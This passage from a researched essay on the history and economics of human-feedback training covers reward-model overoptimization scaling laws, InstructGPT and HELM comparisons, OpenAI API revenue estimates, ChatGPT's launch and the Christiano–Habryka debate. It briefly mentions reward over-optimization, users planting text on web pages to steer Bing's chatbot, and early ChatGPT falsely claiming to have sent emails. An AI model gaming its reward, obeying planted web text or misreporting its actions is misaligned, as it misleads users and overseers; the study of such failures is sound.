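With β = 0.2, choosing among four answers gives more than half of the largest possible gain. The curve peaks where d = α / 2β = 2.5, at about 1,400 answers, with a gain of α² / 4β = 1.25. Beyond that point, choosing among more answers raises the selected answer's reward score but lowers its true score. The better reward model makes almost no difference with four answers but a big difference with 60,000. A developer who optimizes lightly would therefore gain little from a larger reward model.

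In the experiments, α and β for best-of-n changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β fell as the reward model grew. The highest gain on the reinforcement learning curve is β · e^(α/β − 1), so it is sensitive to β. If α is 0.5, cutting β from 0.20 to 0.18 raises the peak by about a fifth, from 0.90 to 1.07.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the result of a test at n = 60,000 well. This forecast extrapolated the amount of optimization, not the size of the language model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, although other results inside OpenAI differed on whether larger ones needed as many. Penalizing drift from the starting model worked much like stopping training early and did not lead to a higher true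 score at a given distance from that model, though this may depend on the settings they used.

Their formula also implies that a developer can get a larger gain by pausing to collect new comparisons on the improved model's answers and retraining the reward model. Under simplifying assumptions, splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds β · d · log k to the gain. Bai and colleagues had already found that, with the amount of data held equal, labelers clearly preferred a model trained partly on comparisons from earlier improved models.

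OpenAI had used a 6B reward model even for the 175B InstructGPT, so in late 2022 a larger one was an obvious improvement to try, if someone could train it stably. The experiment's main weakness is that it used another reward model as the ground truth. That ground truth would include any consistent mistakes by human labelers, so the curves would not show them as over-optimization. The shape of the curve did hold outside the original setting. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on comparisons, using GPT-4's judgments as the ground truth. It also reported that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length.

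### What a small model could not replace

Raters preferred a 1.3B model to a 175B one, but an editing task gives reason to doubt that a small trained model could do a large model's job. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) gave models a sentence containing up to ten offensive words and asked them to remove up to three specific ones. An answer counted only if it matched the correct sentence exactly.

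| Approximate size | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 350M | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3B | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7B | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175B | 38.5% | 35.6% |

The 1.3B InstructGPT succeeded 2.5% of the time, against 38.5% for the 175B GPT-3. At any given size, training made much less difference. It helped a little at 1.3B and hurt at 6.7B, and the gap of about three points at 175B could be chance. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the models it sold, so the sizes in the table are estimates from EleutherAI, an open research group. The models it sold were also trained somewhat differently from those in the InstructGPT paper. The test is therefore good evidence about size but weaker evidence about the 1.3B model that labelers had preferred.

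The same researchers also found that this type of training, which had left performance on word removal about the same, clearly improved summarization, where answers vary in quality. They had models summarize 100 Reddit posts and asked people to compare the results with summaries the posters had written. People preferred the 175B InstructGPT's summary 35% of the time and the 175B GPT-3's 19% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies that InstructGPT would beat GPT-3 about 70% of the time, though each win rate has a margin of error of four or five points and chained estimates tend to exaggerate differences.

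Both results can hold because a win rate averages over requests. Suppose a small model can handle 90% of requests, and on those it wins 70% of comparisons with a large base model because it follows instructions better. On the other 10%, it always fails and loses. Its overall win rate of 63% looks like a success, but the model would be useless to a customer who makes only the requests it fails on.

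In November 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford published a much broader comparison, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). They tested 30 models from 12 organizations on 42 sets of tasks, usually with five worked examples in the prompt. Before then, the average model had results on only 18% of HELM's 16 main task sets, so comparisons between companies were unreliable.

OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a model tuned to follow instructions, was the most accurate model in HELM, winning more than 90% of its head-to-head comparisons on the main tasks. A 530B base model from Microsoft and NVIDIA came second, and a 52B Anthropic model trained with human feedback came third, despite being a tenth of the size. Liang and colleagues concluded that human feedback was an efficient way to improve accuracy. That is plausible, but Anthropic had also trained its base model on different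 data, and HELM did not include that base model, so the results do not isolate the effect of the feedback.

The 52B model still did worse than the 530B model on tests of knowledge. Answering questions from memory, it was right 28.7% of the time on one set, compared with 38.5% for the larger model. On a test of facts from Wikidata-style records, it scored 22.3% and the larger model 34.3%. The two did about equally well on most other tasks.

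Within each company's family of models, including OpenAI's tuned ones, larger versions were more accurate. Every model that won clearly more than half of its comparisons had at least 50B parameters. Liang and colleagues cautioned that their prompts were probably a poor fit for small models, and that fine-tuning a small model for one task might work better.

Their own results also show how much prompt format can change a ranking. On a set of science questions, Anthropic's 52B human-feedback model scored 69.6% when it saw all the possible answers at once, and 55.8% when it rated each answer separately with an adjustment for how likely the answer was by itself. A 175B base model from Meta scored 30.9% and 58.6% in the same two formats. The human-feedback model led by almost 40 points in the first format, trailed slightly in the second, and led by 11 points when each model used its best format.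 The format could easily have misled a company choosing a model from a single published score.

### The forecast these results allowed

By late November 2022, an observer could reasonably expect human-feedback training to keep winning preference comparisons on models larger than any in these studies, by about the margin already seen. OpenAI's result at 175B parameters and Anthropic's finding that the margin stayed roughly constant up to 52B directly supported this. The observer also had good reason to expect that knowledge, precision and other hard abilities would still depend mostly on the size of the base model. Spending on feedback and spending on size were therefore complements, since feedback made a model's abilities easier to use and size added to them.

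The forecast was weakest beyond 175B, where nobody had published a comparison with and without human feedback. Gao and colleagues' 6B model gained less than their 1.2B one, a small hint that a much larger base model would leave less room for improvement. Labelers might also have missed the remaining improvements, as they seem to have done between 13B and 52B. A forecast of about an 80% chance of a substantial preference gain at the next size up would have been better supported than a prediction of the win rate.

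### Work on scaling post-training in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work studies reinforcement learning with far more compute, often with rewards for correct answers instead of human preferences. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1-Zero. That was 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining, compared with less than 2% for all of InstructGPT's extra training. The same study found that the early part of a training run predicts its final performance well, but that a method that performs better with little compute can perform worse with a lot. A small experiment might therefore pick the wrong method even when it accurately forecasts a given method's progress.

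*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) used results from models of 0.5B to 32B parameters on mathematical problems to forecast how a 72B model would learn. Larger models learned more efficiently, but at an equal computing budget the 32B model was ahead of the 72B model at first because it could be trained for more steps. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size for a given training budget follows a predictable power law, as do settings such as the learning rate.

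*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) argues that small models are much more sensitive to training settings than large ones, and that regular scaling trends appear at small sizes only when researchers tune those settings fully. In the earliest study in this history, Wei and colleagues trained every FLAN model with the same learning rate and number of steps, so some of the harm they saw at 8B and below may have come from settings that suited the 137B model. This is a conjecture, since nobody in these studies reran FLAN with better settings, and *Small-Scale Experiments* is mostly about pretraining.

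The closest successor to Gao and colleagues' work fills in something they could not describe cleanly, which is how the gain depends on the amount of human data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the gain that is roughly proportional to

√( min( log M, K ) )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. When K is smaller than log M, more data doesn't help, and when it is larger, further optimization doesn't. They then trained reward models of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With error-free labels, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. With realistic noise in the labels the figure was about 95%, and for the smallest model a plain logarithm fitted about as well.

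Returns to more labels fall steeply. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, doubling the 64,832 comparisons in the 2020 summarization dataset would have raised the gain by only about 3%. A 500-fold increase, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise it by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model in place of people and picked among ready-made answers without training a language model, so the formula still needs to be tested with human labelers.

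## What the public evidence of 2022 implied about money

By mid-2022 an outsider had good reason to think that human feedback made language models better at following requests, and OpenAI had made models trained on it the default on its API. That did not show how much money the improvement was worth. OpenAI did not publish its sales, but it had published its prices and, once, its volume, which was enough to estimate the most its customers could be spending. That estimate also limits how much they could save with a cheaper model, but it gives only a rough sense of how much a better model might earn.

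### The most that customers could be spending

Nine months after the API opened, OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) gave its average output as 4.5 billion words a day. More than 300 applications were using GPT-3 by then, and tens of thousands of developers were building on it. OpenAI charged by the token, and OpenAI's *Pricing* (2022) equates 1,000 tokens with about 750 words, so the volume was

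4.5 billion words ÷ 0.75 = 6 billion tokens a day

Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, cost $0.06 per thousand tokens. If every token had come from Davinci, customers would have paid

6 million × $0.06 = $360,000 a day, or about $131 million a year

The smaller models were far cheaper. The old and new prices below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI cuts prices for GPT-3 by two thirds*. The yearly totals assume that one model produced all 6 billion tokens a day.

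| Model | Price per 1,000 tokens, mid-2022 | Yearly total | Price from 1 September 2022 | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci | $0.06 | $131 million | $0.02 | $44 million |
| Curie | $0.006 | $13 million | $0.002 | $4.4 million |
| Babbage | $0.0012 | $2.6 million | $0.0005 | $1.1 million |
| Ada | $0.0008 | $1.8 million | $0.0004 | $0.9 million |

The largest assumption is that every token came from Davinci. In mid-2022 the most expensive model cost 75 times as much as the cheapest, so developers with simple work had an obvious reason to use a smaller one. If a fifth of the tokens had come from Davinci and the rest from Babbage, the total would have been $28 million.

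The prices and the volume figure also come from different dates. The mid-2022 prices had apparently been in place for almost two years, so they fit the March 2021 volume well enough, but that volume was out of date by mid-2022. OpenAI said in 2021 that traffic was still growing, and in November of that year it dropped the waiting list for new customers. If volume had doubled by mid-2022, the ceiling would have doubled to $263 million.

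The word count may also understate what customers paid, because OpenAI reported the words its models generated, but customers paid for the tokens in their prompts as well. An application that answers questions about a company's documents may send several pages and get back one sentence. If prompts contained as many tokens as the answers, the ceiling would double again, to about $526 million.

Discounts would reduce revenue. Large customers could contact OpenAI's sales staff, and new users got $18 of free credit. The credit hardly matters, because even if 50,000 developers used all of it, the total would be only $900,000.

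The $131 million figure rests on one assumption that probably overstates spending by a lot and two that may understate it, so it is not a strict upper limit. An observer in mid-2022 could reasonably have concluded that customers were spending between ten million and a few hundred million dollars a year, more likely toward the bottom of that range.

Figures that became public later support the lower end. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, cited company documents projecting revenue of just under $30 million for 2022, and SiliconANGLE (2024) gave the year's revenue as $28 million, mainly from the API. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, note that the figure includes December, the month after ChatGPT's launch, but OpenAI did not yet charge for the chatbot. With the September price cut included, the 2022 ceiling at the old volume is about $102 million,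 more than three times the reported revenue.

There is only a loose bound on OpenAI's 2021 revenue. In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal put the company's revenue to date in the tens of millions of dollars, according to The Decoder (2023).

At the March 2021 volume, $28 million a year is about 1.3 cents per thousand tokens, a fifth of Davinci's mid-2022 price. Unless volume had fallen, customers must have been using mostly cheaper models or paying well below list price.

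### Who would gain from a cheaper model

Labelers' preference for a 1.3B model over a 175B one looked like a way to cut costs. By EleutherAI's estimates, those were the sizes of Babbage and Davinci. If the 300 applications had shared the volume equally, each would have used 20 million tokens a day and paid $1,200 for them at Davinci's price or $24 at Babbage's. Switching would have saved each one about $429,000 a year. (The saving is smaller than the parameter counts suggest, because Davinci was about 135 times as large as Babbage but only 50 times as expensive.)

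OpenAI would have lost in revenue whatever its customers saved. If they had all moved from Davinci to a small model at Babbage's price, they would have had to use 50 times as many tokens for OpenAI's revenue to stay the same. OpenAI could instead have charged more for the small model and kept the difference in running costs, but only until a rival offered something similar.

Rivals to OpenAI were appearing by 2022. AI21 Labs had been selling a large model since the summer of 2021. BLOOM, an open model with 176B parameters, came out in July 2022, and Eteria offered access to it for $0.04 per thousand tokens, with a waiting list. Pandey found in *OpenAI Slashes its Prices by 50%* that even after the September cuts, OpenAI charged twice as much as GooseAI, but less than Cohere. OpenAI said it had cut prices because its models had become more efficient to run, though competition probably played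 a part as well.

Existing customers could have saved at most their total spending, which was tens of millions of dollars or perhaps a little over a hundred million. The gain from better quality has no such limit, because a customer might pay several times as much for a model that does several times as much useful work. If better answers had led customers to triple their spending from the $131 million ceiling, OpenAI would have gained another $263 million a year. But tripling is a guess, and the win rates are equally consistent with a 10% increase.

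Even a year's revenue at the $131 million ceiling would have covered less than a quarter of OpenAI's projected expenses for 2022. The documents Kahn described projected $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for other operations. The Information reported that losses had roughly doubled in 2022 to about $540 million, which implies a loss of some $270 million in 2021.

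Investors nonetheless valued OpenAI at a reported $14 billion in 2021, more than 100 times the ceiling. They were evidently paying for a business much larger than the API. They set that price before OpenAI published the InstructGPT results, so it is not evidence about what human feedback would add.

### Four claims about value

Someone who called the InstructGPT results good commercial news in mid-2022 could have been making any of four claims, for which the evidence ranged from strong to nonexistent.

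The public evidence best supported the claim that the method would work in larger models. OpenAI had tested it at 175B parameters against both a supervised model and a prompted one, and Anthropic had found a roughly constant gain in preference up to 52B. Extending those results to a somewhat larger model was a smaller extrapolation than readers of the 2020 summarization paper had to make.

The evidence gave fair support to the claim that firms would adopt the method because it was cheap. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. By July 2022 a firm could also avoid the cost of building a base model by starting from a free one such as BLOOM. But OpenAI was the only firm known to have used the method in a product it sold, and it had kept its models in beta for more than a year before making them the default. Even then, the default models left out the reinforcement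 learning step. The evidence therefore supported a forecast that firms would collect human judgments and train on them in some way, but gave less support to a forecast that they would copy the whole procedure.

Existing customers would plausibly have paid more for models trained on human feedback, but almost nobody had tested this. The InstructGPT models ranged in price from $0.0008 to $0.06 per thousand tokens, the same range as the ordinary GPT-3 models, so OpenAI was evidently not charging a premium. Customers had already chosen to move about half of the API's traffic to InstructGPT. This showed that many of them preferred it at the same price, but not how much more they would have paid for it.

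A rough calculation suggests that some customers would have paid a good deal more for InstructGPT. Suppose a company uses a model to summarize its own documents, and an employee who costs $20 an hour spends one minute correcting each summary that contains something made up. Each correction costs about 33 cents. In OpenAI's tests on tasks of this kind, 41% of GPT-3's outputs contained made-up content, compared with 21% of InstructGPT's. The difference would save the company nearly 7 cents per summary, more than the 6 cents OpenAI charged for a thousand Davinci tokens. This assumes the employee reads every summary anyway and catches every error, and most uses of the API probably had no such employee. A survey of customers' editing costs would have been better evidence on this claim than another preference test.

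The preference results gave no evidence about whether a mass consumer market would appear. One reason is that OpenAI's prompts came from people who had already signed up for a developer tool. Labelers judged answers to those people's requests, so the tests could not measure how many other people had requests of their own.

A second reason is that a win rate measures only the gap between two models, not how either compares with using no model. A person deciding whether to use a chatbot compares it with a search engine, a knowledgeable friend or not bothering. Those alternatives could be scored too, but no labeler ever compared a model with them.

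Suppose a person uses a model with probability σ(s − a), where s is the model's score and a is the score of the person's usual alternative. Economists often use the same logistic formula for the choice between buying a product and buying nothing. If prompted GPT-3 has a score of 0, the 175B InstructGPT has a score of 0.90, which matches its 71% win rate against prompted GPT-3. The table gives the number of users in a hypothetical population of 100 million.

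| Score of the alternative | Users of prompted GPT-3 | Users of InstructGPT | Extra users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25 million | 0.61 million | 0.36 million |
| 4 | 1.8 million | 4.3 million | 2.5 million |
| 2 | 11.9 million | 25 million | 13 million |

The win rate is 71% in every row, but the number of extra users differs about 36-fold between the top and bottom rows. An observer could have told these cases apart only by knowing the alternative's score. A company could have estimated that score only by offering a model to ordinary people and counting how many came back.

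The public evidence about consumers in 2022 came from other sources and was thin. Some of the applications that OpenAI listed served the public, including an interactive story character who could hold conversations. OpenAI also noted that many of its developers had no traditional background in AI or software engineering, a small sign that interest went beyond specialists. None of this showed how many potential users there were, and a careful forecaster would have considered a wide range of market sizes, including one many times larger than the API's.

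### If it were valuable, others would already be doing it

Some people who discussed human-feedback training at the time judged its commercial value without using preference data. They reasoned that if the technique removed an important obstacle to making money from language models, profit-minded teams would already be working on it. Since few were, they concluded that it probably didn't. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, attributed this "efficiency argument" to Paul Christiano in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka was recalling conversations from the previous two years and warned that the details might be wrong.

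Christiano replied that OpenAI's researchers had worked on the technique before it was commercially important, and that others would have developed it once it was. In the original post, Christiano argued that human feedback was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", partly because imitation learning worked nearly as well. That may be true even if the efficiency argument is bad, and it is consistent with OpenAI's use of a simpler training method for its default models in 2022. Both Habryka and Christiano were writing in 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous, so neither account is a clean record of what people believed in 2022.

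The logic of the rule is sound where many capable competitors are looking for the same opportunities. Suppose that n teams could exploit the technique, and that if it were valuable each would independently have started work on it with probability r. Suppose also that no team would bother if it were worthless. If the prior probability that it is valuable is π, then after seeing that nobody is working on it, the probability becomes

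π(1 − r)ⁿ / [ π(1 − r)ⁿ + 1 − π ]

With π = 50% and r = 10%, inaction by 50 teams lowers the probability to 0.5%, while inaction by three teams lowers it only to 42%.

In 2021 and early 2022, the number of firms able to set up a human-feedback system was much closer to three than to 50. A team needed a model large enough to be useful and labelers it could trust, and ideally had customers whose requests it could train on. Habryka wrote that apart from OpenAI, the only lab focused on capabilities to have set up its own system was Anthropic, and that many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI. Habryka argued from this that other firms would not have developed the technique soon on their own. Even if the count misses a team or two, it also shows that only a few firms' inaction could have been informative.

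The premise that nobody was working on human feedback was also partly false. OpenAI, the firm with the most obvious commercial use for the technique, was putting it into its main product. Google was working on the same problem, that models didn't do what users asked, through instruction tuning and by training LaMDA on labelers' ratings. Outsiders can also see only the work that firms disclose. Even a firm persuaded by the InstructGPT paper in March 2022 would have had little to show by midsummer, since OpenAI's project took about nine months.

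The rule also treats a small current market as evidence that the technique doesn't work. Kahn reported that Google earned $120 billion from search in the first nine months of 2022. At that rate, its search business took in $131 million, the ceiling on a year of API sales, in about seven hours. A manager there could have believed that human feedback would double OpenAI's business and still have had more valuable projects to work on. Large firms' inaction was therefore some evidence that they didn't expect a big market soon, but weak evidence about whether the technique would be important if one appeared.

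Soon after the InstructGPT paper came out, Eric Chu, a former member of the MIT Media Lab, wrote in *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, "I think it'll be a big deal". He argued that even people who cared only about capabilities should be interested in "equal performance" from about a hundredth of the parameters. That overstates the finding, because although labelers preferred the small model's answers to customers' requests, the large model was still far better at tasks such as translation. The newsletter article *A Kinder, Gentler Language Model* reported the same comparison but presented it as important mostly for reducing bias and misinformation.

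Chu's post doesn't forecast sales, and one correct hunch is weak evidence that the outcome was foreseeable, since people have little reason to remember posts that were wrong. Its proposed research directions are more useful. Chu wanted to separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the human data, and to learn from feedback given after deployment and from users' implicit preferences. Learning from those two sources would have brought the evidence closer to what customers do.

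## ChatGPT and the dispute over what human feedback contributed, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 OpenAI lent a prototype chatbot to friends and relatives of its staff. The testers brought their own requests, saw one answer at a time and could stop whenever they liked, so they behaved more like customers than preference-test labelers do. Their use of the chatbot was the last small-scale evidence before the public launch.

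### About fifty testers

About 50 people tested the chatbot, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT*, published two years later. Nick Turley, who became ChatGPT's head of product, emailed each of them daily. Liam Fedus, an OpenAI researcher, could not recall exact figures but thought that about 10% had used the chatbot daily. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. But John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the project, told Manke, a writer at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 that 30 or 40 people had tried it and "no one really raved about it".

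Ten percent of 50 is five people. A 95% confidence interval contains the true rates p that could easily have produced that count, which are those satisfying

|0.10 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / 50 )

Solving for p gives a range of about 4% to 21%. With three or four daily users among 35 testers, the range would be about 3% to 26%.

These ranges assume a random sample of eventual users, but the testers knew OpenAI's staff and were probably more patient with a prototype than the public would be. A daily email from one of its makers gave them another reason to open it. Fedus was also recalling the figure after the product had become famous. All of this probably pushed the figure up, so the lower half of the range deserves more weight.

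The test had no comparison group either. Daily use by a tenth of the people who tried a product would be very high for tax software but very low for a messaging app. OpenAI could have given half the testers a chatbot without human-feedback training, but the groups would have been too small to show much. With 25 people in each group and no daily users in one, the other would have needed at least six for the difference to pass the usual test of statistical significance.

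The two founders were the more promising sign. Someone who spends a working day with a product will probably pay for it, and a small share of heavy users can sustain a subscription business. But with only two people, both could easily be unusual.

Even a perfect estimate of daily use would have left the bigger unknown untouched:

daily users = people who try it × share who use it daily

OpenAI had given the chatbot to every tester, so the test could inform only the second factor, the share of people who would use it daily after trying it. At a rate of 4% to 21%, there would be 1,200 to 6,300 daily users if 30,000 members of the public tried it, and 1.2 million to 6.3 million if 30 million did. In November 2022 the test was a fair reason to run a cheap public trial, but no basis for forecasting how many people would try the chatbot.

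### A million users in five days

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The Verge reported that most employees had guessed in an internal poll that it would get between 10,000 and 50,000 users, and that colleagues called a suggestion of a million wildly optimistic. The programmer and blogger Willison quoted a similar account from The Atlantic, in which employees bet on the first week's total and nobody went above 100,000. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days.

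Later estimates of the early audience vary. Chow (2023) reported in TIME that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users in January, based on data from the web-traffic firm Similarweb, while The Verge reported more than 30 million users after two months. The Swiss bank UBS, also using Similarweb's data, estimated that ChatGPT averaged about 13 million visitors a day in January, or 13% of the 100 million monthly estimate. This doesn't quite measure what Fedus described, since different people could have visited on different days. Still, it suggests that the testers were a reasonable guide to how often people would use ChatGPT, and that OpenAI's staff had instead misjudged how many would try it.

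The OpenAI employees in the office poll had better evidence than any outsider, because they could see the win rates, the API's traffic and the test group's reactions. An office poll is not a careful forecast, but if the preference results had clearly pointed to a mass market, someone at OpenAI should have guessed higher.

Staff guessed low partly because they were comparing ChatGPT with GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training in August 2022. Schulman told Manke that nobody at OpenAI was very excited about a chatbot built on a weaker model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The public had not seen GPT-4, so people compared ChatGPT with a search engine or had nothing to compare it with.

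OpenAI also had reason to be cautious from experience. It had shown a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022 and attracted almost no attention. Fedus told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that earlier attempts at general-purpose chatbots made success look unlikely, although the private test had given the team some confidence. When asked after the launch what was driving ChatGPT's popularity, Jan Leike replied, "we don't understand. We don't know."

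### Five changes at once

The contribution of human feedback is hard to isolate, partly because ChatGPT's release combined a stronger underlying model, dialogue training, human-feedback training, a free and simple web page, and a great deal of publicity.

ChatGPT was built on a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. According to OpenAI's launch post (2022), people taught the model dialogue by writing conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had rewritten as dialogue. The human-feedback training followed the InstructGPT recipe, except that people ranked alternative versions of messages from conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI repeated this process several times.

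The publicity was partly a result of the other changes, because a better model gives more answers that people are impressed by and share. Users filled Twitter with screenshots, and the launch coincided with NeurIPS, a major AI conference, where The Verge says ChatGPT was soon all anyone talked about.

Earlier systems had some of these features but not all of them.

| System | GPT-3.5 base | Dialogue training | Reinforcement learning from a reward model | Free public chat page |
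|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002, 2022 | Yes | No | No | No |
| text-davinci-003, 28 November 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | No | Yes | No | Yes, in the US |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 shows that a free chat page was not enough to make a chatbot popular. Only text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which OpenAI sold through its API, differ in just one of the factors compared. They allow the cleanest comparison, but only of answer quality. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 two days before ChatGPT, which left too little time to see whether it would attract many customers.

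By Schulman's account, dialogue also improved the human feedback, so some of the gain belongs to both. He told Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, a 2024 podcast interview, that the earlier instruction-following models had a badly defined job, to complete a text "in a nice or helpful way", which confused both the model and the labelers. People already had an idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so dialogue made it easier to write and judge answers consistently.

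### Christiano, Habryka and the missing comparison

In a January 2023 comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver Habryka disputed Paul Christiano's claim that human feedback mattered little to revenue because imitation learning worked nearly as well. Habryka thought human feedback was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact. He considered ChatGPT's impact equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI.

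The argument over the $10 billion was mostly about what counted as AI spending. Habryka included all spending on AI, even inside companies such as Google, and put the total at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano had meant a much narrower category, and he accepted an increase of 2% to 5% in Habryka's total. They still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's effect came from human feedback.

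Christiano thought it mattered more than human feedback that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users instead of serving developers, that the chatbot was easy to access, and that most people had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. He expected that supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

Habryka's comparison with GPT-3 is weak evidence because, as Christiano pointed out, the underlying model had also improved between 2020 and 2022. Habryka's better argument was that human feedback lets a developer control a model in many small ways without writing an example of each, and in particular can stop it from saying offensive things, which Habryka considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano replied that demonstrations allow finer control than rankings, although supervised fine-tuning works less well,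 and that earlier chatbots failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

Schulman later described a fix that supports Christiano's view of how much data such control requires. Early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent an email or called a car. OpenAI collected examples of the model explaining that it couldn't do such things, and Schulman recalled that about 30 were enough. What the model learned also applied to abilities that the examples didn't mention.

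Much of the disagreement was about what to compare human feedback with. Its effect looks enormous when the baseline is GPT-3, but smaller when the baseline is the best other way of training the same model. Christiano made the second comparison in a footnote added long after the post, calling human feedback "great" but saying that people overestimated its practical effect relative to the methods that would have replaced it.

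### Bing's chatbot as a natural experiment

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and it soon became notorious for hostile replies. Habryka saw the chatbot as a test of what human feedback contributed. Relying on guesses by the writer Gwern, Habryka believed that Microsoft had spent months training it with the next-best method, supervised fine-tuning on chat transcripts. Habryka called the result "economically unviable". If Habryka was right, a modest difference in average quality would hide a huge difference in commercial value.

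Gwern added that average accuracy on harmless test questions is a poor guide to losses when users deliberately provoke a product. Another commenter guessed that supervised fine-tuning and human feedback differ modestly in how many good answers they produce and more in how many bad answers they prevent, and that companies decide what to release largely based on the bad answers. This is plausible because a win rate counts an insulting answer as one lost comparison, while a famous company might withdraw the product over it.

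Bing is nevertheless poor evidence for the claim, because outsiders were guessing how Microsoft had trained the model. OpenAI's statement, which Heaven printed, said the chatbot ran on a next-generation model that Microsoft had customized for search and incorporated advances from ChatGPT. The chatbot also read web pages, and users planted text on them to steer it, which they couldn't do with ChatGPT at the time. One commenter observed that Bing repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither was trained with reinforcement learning. That points to careless supervised fine-tuning rather than a limit of the method.

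Patel asked Schulman whether anyone could have built ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning tools. Schulman's answer is better evidence than an outsider's would be, because he knew how OpenAI had trained its chatbot. He thought that if GPT-3.5 had been available for fine-tuning, someone outside the company could have made something "decently close". In his view, a single round of training on answers written by people would not have been enough, because a model struggles to match text that it might not be able to produce itself. Several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs could have come "pretty close", but would have been difficult.

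This supports both Christiano's view that reinforcement learning was replaceable and Habryka's view that replacing it would have been laborious. It also makes their positions harder to separate, because people who correct a model's outputs are giving it human feedback in the everyday sense, even without a reward model. The evidence favors Christiano on this point if human-feedback training is defined narrowly, as it usually is, and Habryka if the term covers any training on people's judgments of a model's outputs.

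### text-davinci-002 against text-davinci-003

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, traced text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 to the same base model, code-davinci-002. OpenAI made text-davinci-002 with the supervised method it used for its default models in January 2022, and made text-davinci-003 by adding reinforcement learning against a reward model.

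Ye and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task. The models performed about equally on most tasks, but text-davinci-003 was worse at classifying sentiment and at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. On 331 sentences from laptop reviews, without examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 identified the writer's attitude 83.6% of the time, against 86.4% for text-davinci-002. Leike had similarly said at the release that the new model "scores higher on human preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable" (The Decoder, *GPT-3.5*, 2022).

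Tests of ease of use gave a different result. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compared text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, on classifying 250 Yelp reviews. With four solved examples in the prompt, the older model scored 91.6% and the newer one 87.2%, a difference of 11 reviews that could be due to chance. Without examples, text-davinci-003 scored more than 30% higher than the older model and about as well as the older model did with examples. It also followed requests for rhyme and meter that text-davinci-002 mostly ignored.

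A developer who already had a good prompt would have gained nothing on the Yelp task, but someone typing a request for the first time would have gained a lot, and nearly all of ChatGPT's users were in that position. The API's customers were therefore a poor guide to how much consumers would value the change.

Scale AI had supplied OpenAI with the human feedback, so it had a reason to look for improvement. Its other preference result is less convincing. On a sample of 100 outputs, its raters preferred text-davinci-003's explanations about 75% of the time, but the model also wrote about 65% more than its predecessor, text-davinci-002, under identical prompts. When asked for a one-sentence summary, it averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for text-davinci-002. OpenAI listed wordiness as a fault in ChatGPT too, and blamed it partly on trainers who preferred longer answers. Some of the Scale raters'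 preference may therefore reflect length, as it did with the Reddit summaries.

OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models. It kept the price the same, as it had with the first InstructGPT models, so there is no evidence of how much more customers would have paid.

### A thousand good examples

Christiano's claim about imitation got an early test in May 2023. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used supervised learning to fine-tune a 65B base model from Meta on just 1,000 examples, with no human comparisons or reinforcement learning. They chose 750 examples from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves, in the uniform style of a helpful assistant.

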